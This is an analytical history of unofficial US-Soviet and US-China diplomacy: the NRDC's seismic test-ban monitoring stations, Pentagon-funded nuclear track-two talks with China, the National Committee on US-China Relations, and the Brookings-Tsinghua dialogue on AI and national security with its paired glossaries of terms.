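One of the project's recordings shows a chemical explosion of only 10 tons (0.01 kilotons) 255 kilometres away. The signal is clear even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand arrived at about the same time. Cochran (1989) reports in a chapter of *New Technologies and the Arms Race* that American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions in September 1987 to test the stations' sensitivity and study how high-frequency waves travelled.

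These results were encouraging, but nobody had tried to hide the explosions, and three stations around one site could not show how well a network would perform across the whole Soviet Union. Seismologists still disagreed in 1988 about how well such a network would work. Cochran later told the sociologist Metta Spencer, in *Tom Cochran (NRDC), 1995*, that about 25 stations in the former Soviet Union could verify a limit of roughly one kiloton, even if explosions were muffled in underground cavities.

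Some scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, thought it was a mistake to seek a verifiable total test ban. Their paper *Seismic verification of underground explosions* calls such a ban "a contradiction in terms", because no technology can rule out very small tests. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted that some tests would always be too small to detect, but thought a total ban could still be worth having if those tests mattered little. The choice therefore depended partly on how dangerous a few very small Soviet tests would be, which seismic monitoring could not determine.

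The stations were also useful in a separate dispute. A 1974 treaty limited tests to 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from the size of its waves, using a formula of the form

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for local rock.

The American formula came largely from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves, so the same bomb looks bigger in Kazakhstan. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) gives the example of an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska, which the Nevada formula put at 300 kilotons. The Air Force's scientific panel accepted in 1977 that a correction was needed, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, so some legal Soviet tests looked illegal.

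The NRDC's stations could help determine the correction by recording American tests, even if they recorded no Soviet ones. Seismic waves weaken by the same amount travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as in the other direction, and the American government knew how large its own tests were. Cochran said in 1987 that the early data were consistent with Soviet compliance.

Officials also misused the uncertainty that remained. They put the error in their estimates at a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had only about a 1 in 40 chance of measuring at or below the legal limit of 150, and an equal chance of measuring above 600. Stations inside the Soviet Union would have reduced the error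 further by letting seismologists combine several kinds of wave. Two independent methods would have cut the factor to about 1.6, and three to 1.5.

### Visas and the stations in Nevada

The administration let the project go ahead, granting an export licence for the equipment in little more than a week, and the NRDC said that some officials had quietly helped. But Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, publicly criticised the project, and the government made the other half of the exchange very difficult.

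In September 1986 the NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to help choose three sites around the Nevada Test Site. The Reagan administration delayed their visas, then said they could visit the sites only if they first watched an American nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, which measures yield with a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The Soviet government refused, and its scientists got only seven days in the United States. Working in California, they picked the sites from slides, maps and rock samples. A Nevada university team installed temporary instruments without them in February 1987.

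The administration wanted Soviet agreement to CORRTEX before it would ratify the 1974 treaty, and a government is entitled to put its own negotiations ahead of a private group's. But CORRTEX could not help verify a total ban, since a country that tests in secret will not invite inspectors to lay a cable beside the bomb. Van der Vink and Paine quote Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, as saying that some officials saw this limitation as an advantage because time spent on CORRTEX would delay a ban.

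*The Soviet-American Project on Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018), a Russian history of the project, describes obstruction on both sides. The Soviet defence ministry and the ministry that built nuclear weapons opposed monitoring agreements with the United States. Soviet censors cut articles about the alleged treaty violations out of Western journals in libraries, including those arguing that there had been no violations.

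The NRDC threatened to sue over the visas, and Cochran says the government gave in after Congress changed the law slightly. Velikhov came to Nevada in 1988 to watch a chemical explosion set off to test the American stations.

### The warhead on the *Slava*

On the flight back from Nevada, Cochran and Velikhov planned another experiment. Gorbachev wanted a treaty limiting nuclear cruise missiles on ships, but neither side knew how to check which ships carried them. A Soviet institute director had told Velikhov that instruments could detect warheads from miles away, and Velikhov had passed this on to Gorbachev before anyone had tested the claim.

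On 5 July 1989, American and Soviet scientists took radiation detectors aboard the *Slava*, a Soviet cruiser off Yalta that carried one nuclear-armed cruise missile in a launcher. The Americans' germanium detector worked, but only when it was right on top of the warhead. A Soviet neutron detector on a helicopter sensed the warhead from about 70 metres. The institute director's system failed. Inspectors might therefore be able to confirm a warhead in a known launcher, but Cochran did not think they could find one deep inside a submarine or an aircraft carrier.

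The trip also led Cochran to carry a Soviet offer to General Colin Powell. A Soviet negotiator had told the Americans that Moscow would remove nuclear warheads from its surface ships, without verification, if Washington did the same. Powell turned the offer down. In 1991 both governments removed such weapons through parallel declarations, but Cochran told Spencer he did not know who in government had pushed for the decision.

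### The effect on the test-ban debate

The project's clearest effect was on Congress. On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests. The NRDC reported that its project had persuaded several moderate members that the Soviet position on verification was changing. The NRDC had an interest in claiming influence, but its explanation is plausible, since Soviet refusal to admit monitors had long been one of the main arguments against a ban. House and Senate negotiators dropped the funding cut that autumn, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland.

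The administration's policy changed much less. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey continue the NRDC's work by installing 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected this while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory. In 1988 a consortium of American universities agreed with the Soviet Academy on a larger network, planned at about 20 stations. According to Cochran, the new operators put their instruments beside the NRDC's stations so that the government could say it was not taking them over.

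In 1988, each government also monitored one of the other's nuclear tests. CORRTEX measured the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the legal limit, while the Soviet news agency reported a measurement of 140 kilotons from distant seismometers.

Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the strategy of delay worked. Their judgement is more convincing because Paine had joined the NRDC by then and had reason to call the project a success. The project had weakened the argument that monitoring was impossible, but it took a new Congress and a new president to act on that. Congress imposed a testing moratorium in 1992, and the Clinton administration later negotiated a comprehensive ban.

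### The charge of Soviet propaganda

The Soviet leadership used the project for propaganda. In its resolution *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), the CPSU Central Committee approved the stations and instructed its propaganda department to promote them with an interview in *Pravda* and a television report featuring the American scientists. Cochran himself says that Velikhov used the Americans' visits to advance Gorbachev's policy of openness.

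But the publicity worked only because the Soviet government had made a real concession, against its own military's wishes. Critics could inspect the data. Openness also exposed Moscow to criticism. In September 1987 Velikhov took the NRDC's party and three members of Congress to a radar station near Krasnoyarsk that Washington said violated the ABM Treaty. The visitors rejected the Pentagon's claim that the station was built to direct missile defences, but they agreed that its location broke the treaty, which suggests that the NRDC was not just serving Soviet propaganda. The Soviet government admitted the violation two years later.

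### The 2018 inquiry

The NRDC later worked on pollution and climate change in China, and faced a similar accusation. On 5 June 2018 Rob Bishop, the Republican chairman of the House Committee on Natural Resources, and Bruce Westerman, who led its oversight subcommittee, wrote to the NRDC's president to ask whether the group should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which covers people who do political work for a foreign principal. According to Inside Climate News' *GOP Congressmen Launch ‘Foreign Agent’ Probe Over NRDC’s China Program*, they also wanted records of any payments from Chinese officials.

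The congressmen cited the NRDC's meetings with senior Chinese officials, its work with government bodies in China and its litigation against the US Navy over naval exercises. They wrote that the NRDC seemed to practise "self-censorship" about China, according to ChinaFile's *Letter from U.S. Congress Questions U.S. NGO’s Ties to Chinese Government* (2018). They also suspected that its need for access to Chinese officials had affected its positions on American policy, according to The NonProfit Times' *House Seeks Explanation on NRDC, China Connection*.

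The lawsuits are weak evidence, because the NRDC's founders set it up to sue the American government. The point about access is more serious. An organisation that needs Chinese officials' goodwill has a reason to soften its criticism of them, whether or not anyone asks it to. But being tactful is different from acting at a foreign government's request or under its control, which is what FARA covers.

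The NRDC publicly replied that it worked "on behalf of every American" and that its goals were in the national interest. ThinkProgress' *House Republicans escalate crusade against environmental groups working in China* reported that it told the committee it did not need to register because it did not work at the behest of foreign governments. The Daily Signal's *House Leaders Question Environmental Group’s Ties With China* reported that the NRDC had answered by the June deadline and had still not registered when the committee sent a similar letter to the World Resources Institute, another environmental group.

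The committee does not appear to have published a finding, and Bishop lost the chairmanship when Democrats took control of the House in January 2019. Roll Call's *House GOP Targets Natural Resources Defense Council* (2018) had described the inquiry as the latest of several into groups that opposed Republican environmental policy. A later letter from Senator Cruz's office about environmental groups and FARA cited the 2018 letter and referred to the NRDC's "obvious ties to China".

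### Whether an advocacy group can be a credible intermediary

The NRDC called itself an "honest broker" in 1986, but one of its stated aims was to demonstrate that verification was no obstacle to a ban, so it had announced its conclusion before collecting any data. The results were credible because it left the measurements to university seismologists who did not have to share its politics. Jonathan Berger, who helped lead the Scripps team, said in the Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists* that he wanted to keep his distance from any political leanings the NRDC had. He also suspected that the Soviet government had motives beyond science, but thought the experiments worth doing anyway.

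The NRDC's position was even an advantage in Moscow, where Cochran thinks the political content of his proposal helped attract Velikhov. It was less welcome in Washington. Cochran told Spencer that in the Gorbachev years the NRDC had much better access to Soviet decision-makers than to American ones. Its access in Moscow depended heavily on Velikhov, and it shrank when Boris Yeltsin replaced Gorbachev and the two governments began working together directly.

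The partners also found it hard to bring the opposing sides together. In February 1987 Velikhov held a workshop in Moscow to break the deadlock over visas and invited experts from the American weapons laboratories, but none came.

An advocacy group can therefore do some of an intermediary's work credibly, especially when outsiders can check the results. It is less suited to chairing talks with officials whose policy it campaigns against. This would be a larger handicap in AI, where no instrument 200 kilometres away can show whether a company has tested its model properly, and most of what a convener can offer is an account of what people said in private.

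## Unofficial US-China talks before AI: the National Committee and the nuclear dialogues

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations is a New York nonprofit that has organised exchanges with China since the 1970s, mostly with private money. Between 2004 and 2019, other American organisations held regular talks with Chinese experts and officers about nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon paid for nearly all of them. Unlike the NRDC, none of these organisations was campaigning for a treaty, and American officials were much more willing to work with them. The Pentagon's support helped attract senior people to the nuclear talks, but it also meant the Pentagon could end them.

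### Table tennis and the National Committee

A group of scholars and civic, business and religious leaders set up the National Committee in 1966, when the United States had no diplomatic relations with the People's Republic of China. They wanted Americans to know more about the country and to debate policy towards it. John D. Rockefeller 3rd was the first donor, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund and the Ford Foundation followed, and Ford gave $675,000 in 1967. The Committee spent its first years on conferences, research and public education.

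The National Committee's first big exchange came about partly by luck. At the 1971 world table tennis championships in Japan, the American player Glenn Cowan boarded the Chinese team's bus, and the Chinese star Zhuang Zedong shook his hand. Premier Zhou Enlai then invited the American team to China. On 8 April the Committee's executive director, B. Preston Schoyer, cabled the players in Hong Kong, where they were waiting to cross the border. He offered to raise the money if they wanted to invite a Chinese team in return, and they did.

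American table tennis players went to China in April 1971. The Chinese team toured the United States a year later, two months after President Nixon's trip to Beijing, and the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations helped to host this second visit, according to its *Historic First*. The US Table Tennis Association recruited the American players, while the Committee managed the tour and raised the funds. Seven senior Chinese officials came with the 13 players, and Nixon received the team at the White House. People often confuse the two visits. NPR, for example, reported in 2026 that the Committee had sponsored a visit to China by American players in 1972.

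The tour cost $236,000 and brought in $162,000, and the loss led to some bad-tempered letters between the two hosts. Schoyer wrote afterwards that the Committee "lost its shirt" but gained new opportunities for exchanges. Zhou and Nixon both had their own reasons for wanting a thaw, so the Committee had not caused it. But the two governments had no diplomatic relations and needed a private host, and the Committee had donors and could make an offer within days.

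### Former officials and company sponsors

The visit turned the Committee from public education towards arranging exchanges. According to its own history, it was one of only two organisations arranging them before the countries established diplomatic relations in 1979. Its first track-two dialogue ran from 1984 to 2001. It now runs eight, on economics; healthcare; climate finance; the digital economy; maritime issues and international law; exchanges between ordinary people; the rule of law and human rights; and strategic security. It also still educates the American public about China. Four days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Sarah Beran recorded an interview with two specialists for the Committee's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026).

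The Committee gets much of its access through former officials like Beran. They know who in Washington handles a subject and which proposals an administration would reject at once. Dennis Blair, who leads the American side of the digital economy dialogue, is a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence.

Companies, institutions, and individual members and donors fund the Committee. This makes it less dependent on the US government than the nuclear dialogues were, but companies that do business in China have an interest in calm relations and open trade. A critic could reasonably ask whether these companies influence what the Committee's dialogues recommend.

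### The October 2025 agreement

The digital economy dialogue held its eighth round in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. The Committee's counterpart was the China-U.S. Green Fund, whose chairman, Xu Lin, led the Chinese delegation. The two sides published their conclusions as the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025).

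The document ends with the names of 16 Chinese and 8 American delegates, but nobody signed it. The delegates were making recommendations to their governments and could not commit them to anything. Five of the eight Americans worked for investment firms, an insurer, a consultancy or a technology trade association. The Chinese delegates were mainly academics and people from the chip and electronics industries, and included Xiao Qian of Tsinghua. No delegate on either side came from a company that builds frontier AI.

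The delegates expected American restrictions on the most advanced AI chips to continue, though perhaps with exceptions for less advanced ones. They agreed that the restrictions had at first held back Chinese AI developers, who responded by speeding up their own research and using more Chinese chips. They wanted both governments to replace broad bans with permits for uses that do not affect national security, and to treat rare earths, which China restricts, similarly. A joint technical group would clarify the licensing rules and set out how a company could get off a control list.

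The delegates also noted that the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so the two sides may be discussing different things without realising it. They did not expect common safety standards soon, but thought it more realistic to make the two countries' methods of testing AI models compatible, and recommended official talks about this. They proposed that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. They also wanted leading AI companies and safety experts to hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control over AI, protected from changes in the wider US-China relationship.

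The delegates left out some of the hardest questions. They did not define which uses affect national security, although most of the dispute over chips is about this. The same chip can train a medical model or a military one, so a permit based on its intended use is hard to enforce. They did not mention Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. They proposed no way for the two sides to warn each other of AI incidents or to check that neither was attacking data centres, even though the 2015 promise on cyber theft failed partly because nobody could verify it. They also left out AI in weapons, which the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University discuss in a separate dialogue.

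The delegates' plans for their own dialogue were also more modest than their advice to governments. They suggested a separate discussion of AI centred on commercial uses, compatible systems and good business practice. These topics would suit the delegates, but discussing loss of control over AI would require different participants.

Bessent's aims for the official dialogue a year later, which he announced in a speech to the Committee, included exchanging best practices for testing models. The Committee clearly has access to senior officials. But its delegates were not the only people recommending work on testing, so the similarity between their recommendations and his aims is weak evidence that the idea came from them.

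### Restoring military contacts after 2022

Beran's account is better evidence. It describes how American officials used track-two meetings to explore restarting military talks. China might have refused an official request, and a public refusal is hard to take back.

NPR's report does not identify the dialogues that officials used, so it is not enough evidence to credit the National Committee. Whoever the conveners were, their main contribution was to have meetings already running, with participants who knew each other, when officials needed them. The two governments were also restoring talks they had held before, whereas the organisers of the nuclear dialogues spent years trying to start official talks from almost nothing.

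### The Asia Society's meeting with Chinese officials

The Asia Society, another New York nonprofit that Rockefeller founded, takes part in a dialogue that began in 2023 and includes serving officials. The third round opened in Beijing on 25 August 2026, a month before Xi's visit to Washington. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), which summarises a report by the Chinese state broadcaster, lists Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks among the participants. The agenda covered political trust, trade, and cooperation on AI and other technologies.

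A track-1.5 meeting reaches policymakers more directly because officials hear the discussion themselves instead of reading about it later. But officials are less free than other participants to depart from their government's position, even when they speak in a personal capacity. The broadcaster mentioned government participants only on the Chinese side. If no serving American officials attended, the Chinese government heard the Americans' views first-hand, while the US government had to rely on participants' accounts.

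### How the Pentagon came to pay for nuclear talks

American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories exchanged visits in the 1990s, but the programme ended in 1998 amid allegations of Chinese spying. Presidents Clinton and Jiang agreed in 1997 to hold a high-level nuclear dialogue, but China was then reluctant to start it. In 2002 Bates Gill of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) held an informal discussion in Beijing. Roberts (2020) writes in *Taking Stock*, a collection of reviews by American and Chinese participants, that the discussion went well enough for those present to urge Washington to support a regular dialogue.

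Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, wanted the two militaries to "demystify" themselves to each other. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid about $5 million for 22 meetings between 2004 and 2019, or roughly $230,000 each. The meetings usually alternated between Beijing and Hawaii.

CSIS ran the first meetings together with the Institute for Defense Analyses and RAND, two research organisations that do much of their work for the US government (CSIS, *Conference on U.S.-China Strategic Nuclear Dynamics*, 2006). The Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, later became the main American convener, and the Naval Postgraduate School helped run the Hawaii meetings. The Chinese counterparts were two think tanks, one affiliated with the military and the other with the foreign ministry. According to Santoro and Gromoll's *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (2020),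 the organisers kept the State and Defense Departments informed and consulted them before each meeting about timing, topics and the messages that Washington wanted to send.

Attendance in Beijing grew from 29 people in 2004 to more than 80, even though the organisation had so little independence. Officers from the Chinese nuclear missile force stayed away at first, then sat silently at the back of the room, and eventually presented papers. Chinese participants knew who was funding the talks, and some probably came because what they said would reach the Pentagon.

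### What each side learned

Participants spent the first few years largely on vocabulary. The Chinese disliked the word "deterrence", which to them suggested blackmail, and looked alarmed when Americans talked about strengthening it. Americans used "strategic stability" to mean that neither side had a reason to use nuclear weapons in a crisis or start an arms race, while the Chinese took it to cover the whole relationship, including whether the United States would make room for a rising China. Santoro and Gromoll estimate that reaching a common understanding of such basic terms took four to five years.

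The Americans learned that China took its promise never to use nuclear weapons first more seriously than many of them had assumed. China had built a small force meant to survive an attack and strike back. In 2008 Chinese participants argued in front of the Americans about a high-level review of whether to keep the promise, drop it or add conditions. They said Party leaders wanted to deal with any weakness by improving the missiles before building many more.

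This helped to explain a long quarrel about missile defence. American officials kept assuring China that their defences could stop only a small attack, so a country with China's arsenal had nothing to fear. But China planned to retaliate with the few missiles that survived an American first strike, and a defence that could stop a small attack might stop all of them. American scientists had warned of this danger in the 1960s.

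The Chinese kept asking the United States to accept "mutual vulnerability", meaning that neither country could protect itself from the other's nuclear weapons. Senior Americans replied that this was already a fact, but that no president could say so to voters, Congress and allies such as Japan. Some officials also feared that Chinese leaders would take such a statement as weakness and behave more aggressively in a crisis. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general who contributed to Roberts's collection, writes that the Chinese also came to see that the United States could refuse to rule out using nuclear weapons first without planning to do so.

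The Americans learned the reasons for China's nuclear policy, but not how long it would last. Chinese participants said their country would not seek as many nuclear weapons as the United States, though it might need a larger force than it had. In 2021 researchers found more than 100 new missile silos under construction in western China. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) puts the Chinese arsenal at about 600 warheads and projects 1,000 by 2030. That is still well below the American total, so the participants' assurance may hold, but the assurance gave Washington little idea of how fast the arsenal would grow.

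### Why the talks stopped

The US government also wanted the dialogue to lead to official talks. Presidents Bush and Hu agreed in 2006 to begin them, and the two defence ministries held a single experts' meeting at the Pentagon in 2008. A second was due later that year, but China suspended military exchanges over an American arms sale to Taiwan. In 2010 the Obama administration offered a detailed briefing on its new nuclear policy, but only at an official meeting, and China declined.

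Chinese leaders expected official talks to bring pressure to reveal more about their small nuclear arsenal, which they protected partly through secrecy. They also did not want nuclear weapons to dominate US-China relations as they had dominated relations between Washington and Moscow. After many American requests for official talks, Chinese participants began to argue that these were unnecessary because the unofficial ones worked so well. This put the organisers in an awkward position, because each good meeting gave China another reason to refuse the official talks their sponsor wanted.

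The Americans threatened to withdraw their support. *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations: Time to Move to Track-1 Dialogue* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, 2015) is an account of that year's Beijing meeting. By then several Chinese participants agreed that it was time to move to official (Track-1) talks, but one of them told the Americans that Beijing "was not listening to us".

In 2018 the Chinese organisers postponed the Beijing meeting, citing new American sanctions on the Chinese military's equipment department and its head. No officers from China's missile force came to the 2019 meeting in Hawaii. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency then ended its support. According to Roberts, American officials were learning less from each meeting and preferred to spend the money on dialogues with allies. They also felt they had to carry out their threat. Yao adds that American visas had become harder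 to get and that several Chinese participants had been harassed at American airports, which made others less willing to travel.

The Pentagon's money was useful while both governments wanted the talks, because it paid for research between meetings that gave participants something new to discuss. But the Pentagon wanted the dialogue to lead to official talks. The Pacific Forum could not change this aim, and could not achieve it because only China's leaders could agree to official talks. At a review meeting in 2020, Chinese participants complained that the American hope for official talks had got in the way of a dialogue that benefited both sides.

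A private foundation might have judged the talks by what participants learned and kept funding them. Academics from both countries did hold a smaller track-two exchange in Beijing in the autumn of 2019. But private money would not have persuaded the Chinese authorities to approve the larger meetings or send senior officers to them.

### What the participants concluded

Wheeler's *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (2014) advised the US government to continue such talks but not to expect too much from them. Roberts, who attended most of the meetings and was the Pentagon's senior official for nuclear policy from 2009 to 2013, calls the dialogue a success that exceeded expectations, even though it "failed to launch Track 1". Santoro and Gromoll, who also took part, call it a mixed success. Santoro had helped to organise the meetings, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency also paid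 for their review.

There is good evidence that participants learned a lot, because the reviewers can say what participants learned, and Yao's account from the Chinese side largely matches the American ones. There is much weaker evidence that governments acted on those lessons. Roberts lists informing American policy among the achievements, but he also writes that the United States had not adapted its policy to what its experts had learned. For example, it kept giving China the same reassurance about missile defence. Chinese leaders likewise rejected their own experts' advice to accept official talks.

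Lewis Dunn, a former American arms control official who also contributed to Roberts's collection, is more critical. He complains that participants kept returning to the same grievances and did not build on what they had already agreed. For instance, American and Chinese experts gave separate briefings on missile defence but never followed them with a joint study. In *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, Santoro (2022) also regrets that the talks did little to solve problems, and he thinks nobody can know whether they brought official talks closer.

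Santoro still wants future dialogues to make official talks their explicit goal, and sees little point in reviving the dialogues otherwise. This goal would keep participants focused on what governments need, but it would also repeat the arrangement that failed in 2019, when one government could make the dialogue a failure by declining to take the next step. A convener would do better to promise its funders something the participants can deliver themselves, such as a joint study, and treat official talks as a bonus.

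Santoro organised a round in March 2024, the first in five years. The Americans asked whether China might use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over Taiwan. Santoro told Reuters that the Chinese participants were "absolutely convinced" they could win without nuclear weapons. The State Department confirmed the meeting but said it could not replace official talks, according to Reuters' *US confirms informal nuclear talks with China* (2024).

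## The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security

The Pentagon stopped paying for nuclear talks with Chinese experts in 2019. That October, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing began a privately funded dialogue on AI and national security. It is the longest-running unofficial US-China channel on AI and had held 14 rounds by February 2026. Its American leaders say its members agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and did so at least seven months before Biden and Xi said the same in Lima in November 2024. It is much harder to establish whether unofficial talks influenced the presidents' statement.

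### How the dialogue began

Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, explained his reasons in the January 2025 Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*. By about 2018, systems such as AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, had shown how quickly AI was improving, and people in both capitals were talking about an arms race. Meserole worried that each government would see the other investing in military AI, assume the worst and invest more. He also thought that useful rules on nuclear weapons had started between two superpowers and then spread, and he hoped that rules on AI might do the same.

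According to Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, Brookings proposed a dialogue to Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired the centre, after a session on AI at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum in July 2019. The first round took place three months later.

The Berggruen Institute, a research institute in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation in Australia funded the dialogue, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The two teams have usually met in neutral countries, but met online during the pandemic. Recent rounds were in Munich, Bali, Venice and Dubai.

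Because the funding was private, neither government could end the talks by withdrawing its money, as the Pentagon had done. But Minderoo's founder, Andrew Forrest, is more visible than most donors. He opened the 2025 webinar, where he traced the dialogue to his own conversation with "a very senior leader" and promoted his slogan for military AI, "no harm to citizens". A month later he gave closing remarks at the 12th round, according to Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII* (2025). Pugwash had a similar problem with Eaton, though Forrest has caused much less trouble so far. His slogan does not appear in the published agendas, but a critic could still ask why a donor helps to sum up the discussion.

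### Who takes part

Recent rounds have had between 30 and just over 40 participants. Colin Kahl, who leads the American team, was the Pentagon's top policy official under Biden until July 2023. Ryan Hass of Brookings and R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology both worked in the Obama White House. The team has also included a former head of AI testing for the Air Force and Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, which builds frontier AI.

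In June 2024 a researcher from the Pentagon's National Defense University helped moderate a session in Bali, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the Tenth Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The organisers call the dialogue track two, but a round that includes a serving government employee is close to track 1.5.

Most of the Chinese members are academics. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) names 17 people, including two retired senior colonels from the Chinese military's National Defense University and a director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank. None of the 17 works for an AI company. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". The unnamed members may have the best access to Chinese officials,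 but outsiders cannot tell whether any of them are officials.

### Memos and scenarios

The organisers kept the talks private and published nothing about them for the first few years. Meserole thinks this privacy helped, and so did the dinners and side conversations at early meetings, which meant the participants already knew each other when the pandemic forced them online.

Before the first rounds, each team wrote memos explaining how it understood particular topics. Meserole found the memos on AI's "failure modes", the ways systems go wrong, the most useful. If American planners believe that their Chinese counterparts do not understand how unreliable a targeting system can be, they may expect China to deploy such systems quickly, and rush their own into service to keep up. A Chinese memo that describes the same weaknesses partly undermines this argument, but it shows only what Chinese experts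 understand, and generals may not share their caution.

The teams then moved on to scenarios. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war-gaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, started with short hypothetical cases and later built games for mixed teams of Americans and Chinese. She wrote the scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. In an invented example, an AI-guided drone might mistake a coastguard ship for a warship and sink it. A mixed team would have to work out what each government knew, how it might misread the other's response, and what could stop the fighting from spreading.

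If the drone were openly Chinese, the Chinese participants might feel obliged to defend it. When the scenario doesn't say whose drone it is, both sides can admit that they would want to avoid the accident. Schneider included nuclear weapons in an early scenario and found that people were willing to discuss them. The two teams also took turns proposing scenarios, and each learned from these what the other considered most dangerous.

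But in a real crisis everyone would know whose drone it was, and the two governments might be fighting over Taiwan. A game about a shared accident shows little about how either government would behave if it thought it would gain from escalating. Schneider acknowledges that games can be designed around competition instead, and says that hers also exposed disagreements.

The Chinese members had generally been more sceptical than the Americans that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most tasks, would arrive soon. Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies did not think current methods would produce it, though Xiao said that Chinese scientists were divided on this. Dong Ting of CISS said one reason for the difference was that Chinese start-ups have to earn revenue sooner than American ones and so concentrate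 on applications. Schneider thought the more urgent question was when leaders would believe, rightly or wrongly, that a system was intelligent enough to trust with decisions about war.

The subjects have widened since the early rounds, which covered topics such as identifying targets and complying with the laws of war. At the 14th round in Munich, the teams discussed loss of control, how to sort AI risks into tiers, and misuse by non-state actors, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026).

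### Two glossaries

The dialogue's best-known product, usually called a joint glossary, consists of two separate glossaries. In September 2023 the teams still planned to publish a single one, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023). The Chinese experts had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, with 25 in common. By early 2024 the teams had decided to compare their governments' definitions rather than look for wording both could accept.

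The Americans published their definitions in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) on 30 August 2024, and the Chinese experts published theirs in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). In February 2025 the teams exchanged 20 more terms and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The latest term, added in January 2026, was "loss of control", which the Chinese experts define in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). The two sides' definitions can differ widely, as three entries show.

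| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Once active, it can select and attack targets without further human action. | It is "unacceptable" if it is lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways people cannot predict. It is "acceptable" if people can always intervene. |
| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions, know enough to act lawfully, and have proper training and a well-tested weapon. | People confirm critical steps, such as verifying the target and approving the strike. |
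| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee an AI system. | The system does not pursue the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The term also covers terrorists who use AI to learn about weapons. |

An American and a Chinese colleague could believe they had agreed on a ban while meaning different weapons. Suppose the American proposes banning autonomous weapons and the Chinese colleague agrees to ban the unacceptable ones. A drone that chooses its own targets but has an off switch would be illegal under the American's ban but probably legal under the Chinese one, because the Chinese government seems to count a weapon as unacceptable only if it has all five listed features, including that it can't be switched off.

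The Chinese definition of meaningful human control also requires an operator to confirm each strike, while the American one requires the operator to make informed decisions. An operator who approves a hundred targets an hour, with no time to check any of them, would meet the Chinese requirement but not the American one. The Chinese experts also noted that "meaningful human control" was a scholars' phrase and not an official military term. The Americans had taken their definition from a think-tank paper, and Pentagon policy refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment". A promise to keep meaningful human control would therefore commit both militaries to a term that neither uses officially.

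The entries on loss of control could matter soon, because the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. If a terrorist group used an American model to study nerve agents, a Chinese official might consider this loss of control and expect a warning. An American official would probably call it misuse and might not think the channel covered it.

Dong, who joined the terminology group in 2023, values the exercise for showing why the two sides define things differently. That seems fair, because a negotiator can use the glossaries to learn in an afternoon how the definitions differ, while participants in the nuclear dialogues took four or five years to learn this about "deterrence" and "strategic stability". The glossaries do not commit anyone to anything, and the Americans state that their definitions are not official.

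### Edelman's case for the talks

Edelman defended the dialogue in Brookings' *From Geneva*, a podcast that he and Hass recorded at a United Nations conference and released on 1 July 2026. He said that the talks rest on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. Neither government trusts the other on AI, but both fear an accidental war and worry that terrorists or criminals will use AI to make biological weapons or attack computer networks.

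This sounds different from Meserole's description of a "high trust environment" because the two men were talking about different people. Participants who have met for years may trust one another to keep a confidence, which can be useful even if their governments do not trust each other. This personal trust is fragile because it depends on the same people coming back.

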